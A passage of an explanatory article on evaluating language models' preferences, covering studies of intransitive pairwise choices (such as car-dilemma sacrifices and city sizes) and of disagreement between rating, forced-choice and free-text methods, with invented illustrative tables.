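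Chawla and colleagues tested this rule on seven open models. Each model compared every pair of 50 items many times, with four versions of the prompt and both orders of the options. In one task, the model chose which of two people a runaway car would hit. In the others, it chose the funnier joke, the larger city or the isotope with the longer half-life. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete to save a male executive, and the executive to save an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman to save the athlete.

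Any limited set of answers will contain some violations by chance, so the researchers built a null model, a simulation of what one ranking plus noise would produce. They calculated each item's average win rate, then fitted a curve that predicts the result of a pair from the gap between the two items' rates. The curve could take any shape as long as a larger gap never lowered the chance of winning. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers and measured how far each set fell short of the rule.

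The real answers fell short by more than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. The difference remained when the researchers analysed each prompt version and option order separately, so mixing them can't explain it. In the car dilemmas, the average shortfall was 2.6 to 9.2 percentage points larger than the simulated one, depending on the model, but for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations it was only 0.02 points larger, which is detectable but too small to matter.

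A model can break the rule even if each of its answers follows a consistent ranking. In this invented example, a model considers three responses to an epidemic and is equally likely to prioritize safety, care or cost.

| Priority in that answer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Compulsory quarantine | Paid voluntary isolation | Public information |
| Care | Paid voluntary isolation | Public information | Compulsory quarantine |
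| Cost | Public information | Compulsory quarantine | Paid voluntary isolation |

Quarantine beats paid isolation in two-thirds of the answers, and paid isolation beats information in two-thirds. Quarantine should then beat information at least as often, but it wins only one-third of the time. A Bradley–Terry analysis would give all three options the same score, because each wins half its comparisons overall, and would predict an even split in every pair. Collecting more answers would only make that wrong prediction look more precise. The same caution applies to Mazeika and colleagues' result about lives in different countries, because they also fitted one noisy ranking.

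Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own probability. In the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did.

These rankings aren't necessarily systems of values, because the rule also failed on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. This reflects confusion about Denver, and similar confusion might explain some moral choices. Gemma 4 31B broke the rule in the car dilemmas even though the analysis found only one ranking for it, so switching between rankings can't be the whole explanation. A model might also break the rule by weighing age in one pair and profession in another. Noise that affects similar options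 together could have the same effect, and the researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish such noise from multiple rankings.

A test that compares only security and freedom can't produce circular preferences, because there is no third option. It also can't detect whether a model switches between priorities. A model that chooses security 70 per cent of the time may lean mildly towards it in every answer, or it may firmly prioritise security on some occasions and freedom on others. The noise variance is 0.21 and the average is equally accurate in both cases, but anyone who asks only once gets a single answer rather than the average.

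### Different expression or different method

Disagreement between methods can be hard to interpret, as in GLM-4.7's answers to one situation in the tests by Chetvergov and colleagues. When the model rated the responses separately, it gave the highest mark to focusing on personal growth and building a support network. When it chose between pairs, another response won all eight of its comparisons. In free text, the model recommended seeing a divorce lawyer and making a plan.

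All three answers could come from the same values. A model can approve of a support network without putting it first, and when it writes freely it can suggest a lawyer, which none of the options mentions. People also apply the same value differently when circumstances give them reason to. Ratings predicted choices in every collection and for every configuration with enough data, which supports this reading because it means something carried over from one method to the other.

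But the methods may also have produced the answers. A model can approve of every pleasant statement on a rating scale, but it has to compare two options in a forced choice, and it may fall back on practical advice when someone describes a problem. The common component across unrelated questionnaires supports this explanation, as does the weak relation between questionnaire answers and the replies a model is likely to give.

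A tester can decide between the two for models A and B by testing each subject with each method. The invented figures below show A's rate of recommending the secure action minus B's, in percentage points.

| | Medicine, forced choice | Surveillance, forced choice | Medicine, free text | Surveillance, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values expressed by context | +12 | −6 | +10 | −5 |
| Answers produced by the method | +12 | +11 | −4 | −5 |

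In the first row, the gap depends on the subject and both methods show the same pattern, so A and B really treat medicine and surveillance differently. In the second row, the gap depends on the method and hardly on the subject, so neither method alone can show which model favours security.

The evidence doesn't settle which pattern is more common. The correlations of 0.43 and 0.31 compare the ten values within one model, as profile stability does, so they don't show whether models would keep their order on security under a different method. Because ratings carry over to choices between stated options, a real preference is the more likely explanation for those choices. The free-text measurements are still too incomplete to support a conclusion. Chetvergov and colleagues recommend reporting each method's result separately, along with its scorer and the share of usable answers. Averaging the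 two methods in the second row of the table would give a gap of 3.5 points in A's favour, which matches neither method's result.
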